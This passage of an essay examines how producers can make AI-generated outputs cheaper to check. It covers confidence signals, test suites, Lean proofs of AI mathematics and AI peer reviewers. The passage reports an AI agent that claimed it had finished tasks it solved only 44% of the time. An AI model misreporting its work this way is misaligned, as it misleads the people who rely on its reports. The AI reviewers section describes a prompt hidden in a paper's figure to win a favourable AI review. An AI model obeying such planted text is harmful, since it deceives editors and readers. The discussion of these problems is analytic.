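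Even a successful hire may not increase overall checking capacity. If a project hires an encryption specialist who used to review code for another project, the other project loses that reviewer. Only training new specialists, or paying existing ones to spend more hours checking, raises the total.

Companies can also lend their employees, who may already know the software from using it. According to WP Tavern, Google, GoDaddy and other companies have together pledged thousands of hours a month to WordPress, the program behind many websites. Smaller projects like ESLint rarely get that kind of help.

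## Making outputs cheaper to check

Since skilled checkers are hard to add, it may be easier to save some of their time. The producer can help by attaching evidence that takes less time to check than the output itself. The table lists four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the checker can skip | What the checker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and stated confidence | Searching for the evidence, and reading every part equally closely | Judge whether each source supports the claim |
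| A test that triggers a reported failure | Reconstructing the failure | Decide whether the failure matters |
| A full test suite | Reading code to see whether it does what the tests cover | Consider behavior that no test covers |
| A machine-checked proof | Following the proof | Confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, and judge its importance |

The stronger kinds require less trust in the sender. Anyone can claim to be 99% confident, but the proof checker Lean won't accept a proof with a false step unless Lean itself has a bug. The weaker kinds are more widely available, because almost any text can cite sources, while few claims outside mathematics and software have a formal proof.

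### Sources and stated confidence

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much review the weakest kind of evidence can save. Four AI models did six tasks that are common in financial firms, such as extracting the terms of a fund or checking an account balance against its transactions. Each model worked in three ways:

1. It simply did the task.
2. It also cited a passage for each answer, stated its confidence, and declined to answer if the document didn't support one.
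3. It did all of this, then reread its output against the source and corrected it.

With three repeats, the experiment produced 5,093 scored answers. A reviewer who knows the tool's confidence in each answer can check the least certain ones first and stop once confidence reaches a set threshold. Ahuja chose the threshold using half the cases, aiming to leave errors in at most 1% of answers, and then tested it on the other half.

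| | Plain | With sources and confidence | With a second pass as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Answers a person must review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| The same share, calculated with hindsight | 38% | 40% | 47% |
| Setups that stayed within the 1% error limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Time the tool took | 9.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

Sources and confidence levels showed the reviewer where to look, though they didn't make the answers more accurate. If each of 1,000 answers took two minutes to check, review time would fall from about 33 hours to 16.

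The tool's stated confidence was only a modest guide to whether an answer was right. When one right and one wrong answer were compared, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In three of the 20 setups, a reviewer who trusted the threshold would have left too many errors.

Self-checking helped little. The second pass nearly doubled the tool's running time and reduced the review share by only five percentage points, with no gain in accuracy. Ahuja writes that only the version with a second pass broke the error limit, but the version without one also broke it in three setups. A difference of one setup could easily be chance.

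A company that relies on the hindsight figures could underestimate the work, because someone who already knows where the errors were can skip the tasks that the tool got right. For the plain tool, the burden looks 2.7 times smaller than it is, so a manager might plan for 38 hours of review when the work takes 100. The gap is much smaller for the version with sources and confidence, at 40% with hindsight and 49% without. For the version with a second pass, the hindsight figure is higher, probably because the real threshold let through too many errors.

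Ahuja counted answers and didn't time any human reviewers. The least certain answers may also take the longest to check, in which case reviewing 49% of all answers would take more than 49% of the time needed to review them all. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones.

How much a company gains also depends on how long a check takes:

Time saved per answer = time to do it by hand − share reviewed × time to check

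Suppose an answer takes ten minutes to produce by hand. If checking it takes two minutes, reviewing every answer saves eight minutes per answer, and reviewing only 49% of them saves an average of nine. If checking takes nine minutes, full review saves one minute and partial review saves 5.6. A good confidence signal therefore saves the most time when checking is slow. But tasks that are slow to check often require judgment, and when the models summarized real financial filings, their confidence was barely better than chance.

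### Checking references before submission

Zhao and colleagues conclude that moderators and journals catch only a fraction of the invented references in scientific papers. Authors could run a reference checker before submitting, for a few cents per paper. The checker would flag many genuine references too, but an author who has read the cited works can resolve those false alarms much faster than a stranger can.

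Invented references may also become less common. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did.

A program that only confirms that a cited work exists will then catch fewer errors, but some real sources still won't support the claims that cite them. Authors could attach the supporting passage to each citation. A program could confirm that the passage appears in the source, and the reviewer would only have to judge whether it supports the claim. If this cut the time per citation from ten minutes to two, checking the 62 citations in a typical medical paper would take about two hours instead of ten.

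The program would need access to the sources, and it would make mistakes. About 7% of the passages that Ahuja's tools cited didn't appear in the document. The first count was higher, but file conversion had caused a fifth of the apparent failures, much as garbled PDFs caused İlter's false alarms.

### Tests in place of reading

A test is stronger evidence than a quotation because a checker can run it. But the test has to be sound, and some AI-generated bug reproducers aren't.

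An AI agent's report that it has finished is much weaker evidence. Jarmak describes trials of four models on 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved the task in only 44% of its trials, according to an independent check.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case in which a full test suite replaced most of the work of reading the code. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, a person would need about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year, to read a translation of the same length.

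The job was unusually well suited to tests because the old program already showed what the new one should do. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a language that Bun itself runs, so Sumner could use the same tests on both versions. Rust's compiler also rejects some memory errors that the Zig programmers had to avoid by following a style guide.

By May 9, the Rust version passed 99.8% of the tests, but Sumner saw a "very high chance" of throwing it away, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. He later adopted it, and the team followed up with continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it crash, and 11 rounds of AI security review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June 17. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed", and Willison found convincing signs of the new version in his own copy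 of Claude Code.

Anthropic owns Bun, so it had an interest in presenting the port as a success. But it also relied on the port in its own product, so a failure would have hurt the company, whereas a stranger who sends a maintainer a rewritten program doesn't take that risk.

Most pull requests also lack an old version to compare with. If an AI agent misunderstands what a new feature should do, any tests it writes can repeat the misunderstanding. The maintainer then has to read the tests, which may take as long as reading the code.

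### What Lean removes from a referee's work

Lean can replace even more reading. An author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this reduces the need for repeated manual checking. Ma complained that every reader of an ordinary paper has to reconstruct the argument, but anyone can rerun a Lean check without following the proof.

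On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If two referees spent six hours each on every manuscript, reviewing them all would take about 8,700 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person, and many of the papers would need far more than six hours per referee.

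One 199-page proof shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The formal statement of the theorem takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. A referee can find out whether the theorem is true by reading those nine lines and running Lean instead of working through 199 pages.

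About 45% of the manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof.

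Another paper in the release shows that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, so a referee checking it by hand would have to check those as well. Lean could check all three proofs if they were written as Lean code.

Authors can increasingly supply this evidence themselves. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model formalize their own papers. If this becomes routine, journals could ask for Lean code with each submission and shift much of the checking back to authors. Editors would also get the early, reliable sign of quality that is missing in Achim's model, though it would cover only correctness.

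### What remains for the referee

A referee still has to confirm that the Lean code proves what the paper claims. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

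As of October 10, Leech and colleagues didn't know of anyone who had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena wrote that people still hadn't done all the necessary tests for many of the papers, though it had no reason to expect failures.

Small slips can change a statement's meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0 + 0 = 0. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can also give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a different statement.

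Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the largest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the theorem take up about 5,600 lines. A mathematician would need 56 hours to read them at an assumed 100 lines an hour. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups involved.

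Once experts have checked a definition and added it to Mathlib, later referees can rely on it, which is one reason to formalize carefully. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a poor one would probably do lasting damage. For example, if thousands of theorems came to depend on definitions that nobody had reviewed, referees would have to trace those definitions through a great deal of code.

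Running Lean can also take more memory than a referee's computer has. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, it asked Buzzard to look at the code. His computer ran out of memory, so he declined to vouch for the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few referees could check a proof of that size without such help.

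The kernel can also contain bugs, and AI agents helped find some in 2026. In response, Lean now comes with four additional proof checkers, so an error would have to get past all of them, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One, con-leche, has its own formal proof of consistency and can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner, who created con-leche with Claude's help, has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to. For now, a wrong or irrelevant statement seems a bigger risk than a faulty kernel.

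No proof checker can test whether a theorem matters or whether its authors gave proper credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* covers an earlier release, from August, in which every result came with a Lean proof. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in those proofs.

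Someone also has to explain the results. At Axiom, mathematicians write an academic explanation for each formal proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, which would pay for part of the work of understanding them.

### AI reviewers

Most scientific claims have no formal proof, so journals may use AI reviewers instead. The AI reviews in the AAAI-26 pilot seemed useful but gave people more to read.

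You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that peer review needs AI to test papers, not to imitate human reviews. In their model, reviewers properly verify some papers and judge the rest by superficial signs. Up to a maximum of 100%:

Share verified = reviewing hours available / (papers × hours per conclusive check)

Reviewers with 5,000 hours can verify 50% of 1,000 papers if each check takes ten hours. If AI doubles the number of papers, the share falls to 25%. An AI system that halves the time needed for a conclusive check brings it back to 50%. A system that predicts human scores doesn't raise the share, because it produces more verdicts without verifying anything.

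Authors in the model respond to the odds that reviewers will verify their papers. Suppose that real research effort initially adds 6 points to a paper's score, while the same effort spent on polish adds 10, but only if nobody verifies the paper. When reviewers verify half the papers, polish adds an average of 5 points, so authors still do some real research. When reviewers verify only a quarter, polish adds an average of 7.5 points, and authors do no real research. Conference organizers might not notice, because scores could still have a correlation of 0.8 with papers' true quality.

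Real authors also care about the truth and their reputations, so research effort is unlikely to fall to zero. The argument is more useful where it distinguishes two kinds of AI reviewer. If an AI reviewer only comments that the statistics look weak, the editor has to find out whether that is true. If it reruns the analysis, gets a different number and supplies the script, anyone can confirm the problem.

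Authors can also deceive an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper in a biomechanics journal that had an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny text that matched the color of the graph. The publisher later retracted the paper. You et al. cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with the conference's checklist, but authors could fool it with made-up justifications.

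Newer models are harder to fool with hidden instructions, but Queen and Zou found that they can still be fooled. They also found that AI judges' preference for their own output has become stronger. That preference is a particular concern when the same model writes and reviews a paper.

Another risk is that human reviewers do less. Hakobyan (2026) models how AI reviewers displace human effort. Suppose a person who spends six hours on a paper catches 70% of serious errors, and an AI reviewer independently catches 60%. Together they catch 88%. If the person relies on the AI, spends only two hours and catches 30%, together they catch 72%.

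That is still slightly better than the person alone, and it saves four hours. But if a paper fools the AI completely, only the person's 30% remains. An editor could reduce this risk by withholding the AI's comments until the reviewer has submitted a review, though that would give up most of the time savings.

### Who answers for an error that both AIs miss

If one AI system writes a paper and another approves it, both can miss the same error. Adding automated checks may not help if they all rely on the same wrong assumption. In Ahuja's study, one of the expected answers was wrong, so two models lost points for correct answers, while a third seemed perfect because it made the same mistake. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing that the result looked implausible.

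An AI system can't pay damages or lose a career, so a person or company has to answer for its errors. It makes sense to hold the sender responsible for the output, since they chose to submit it and could have checked it further. A journal that replaces its human reviewers with AI should also answer for that decision. But a volunteer maintainer who accepts a change because it passed the tests shouldn't have to compensate anyone for a fault the tests missed.

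Formal responsibility for an output doesn't compensate the people who relied on it. OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts within a day and keeps a public record of corrections, but any mathematician who had already started building on those manuscripts would still have lost the time.

A producer could back its evidence by offering to pay people who find errors. If OpenAI had promised $10,000 to the first person to find the error behind each withdrawn manuscript, the three withdrawals would have cost it $30,000. That is about $42 for each of the 722 manuscripts, far less than the cost of a referee's time. The total would rise as people found more errors. The offer would probably also attract false claims, as curl's bounties did, but OpenAI would have to pay its own staff to check them.
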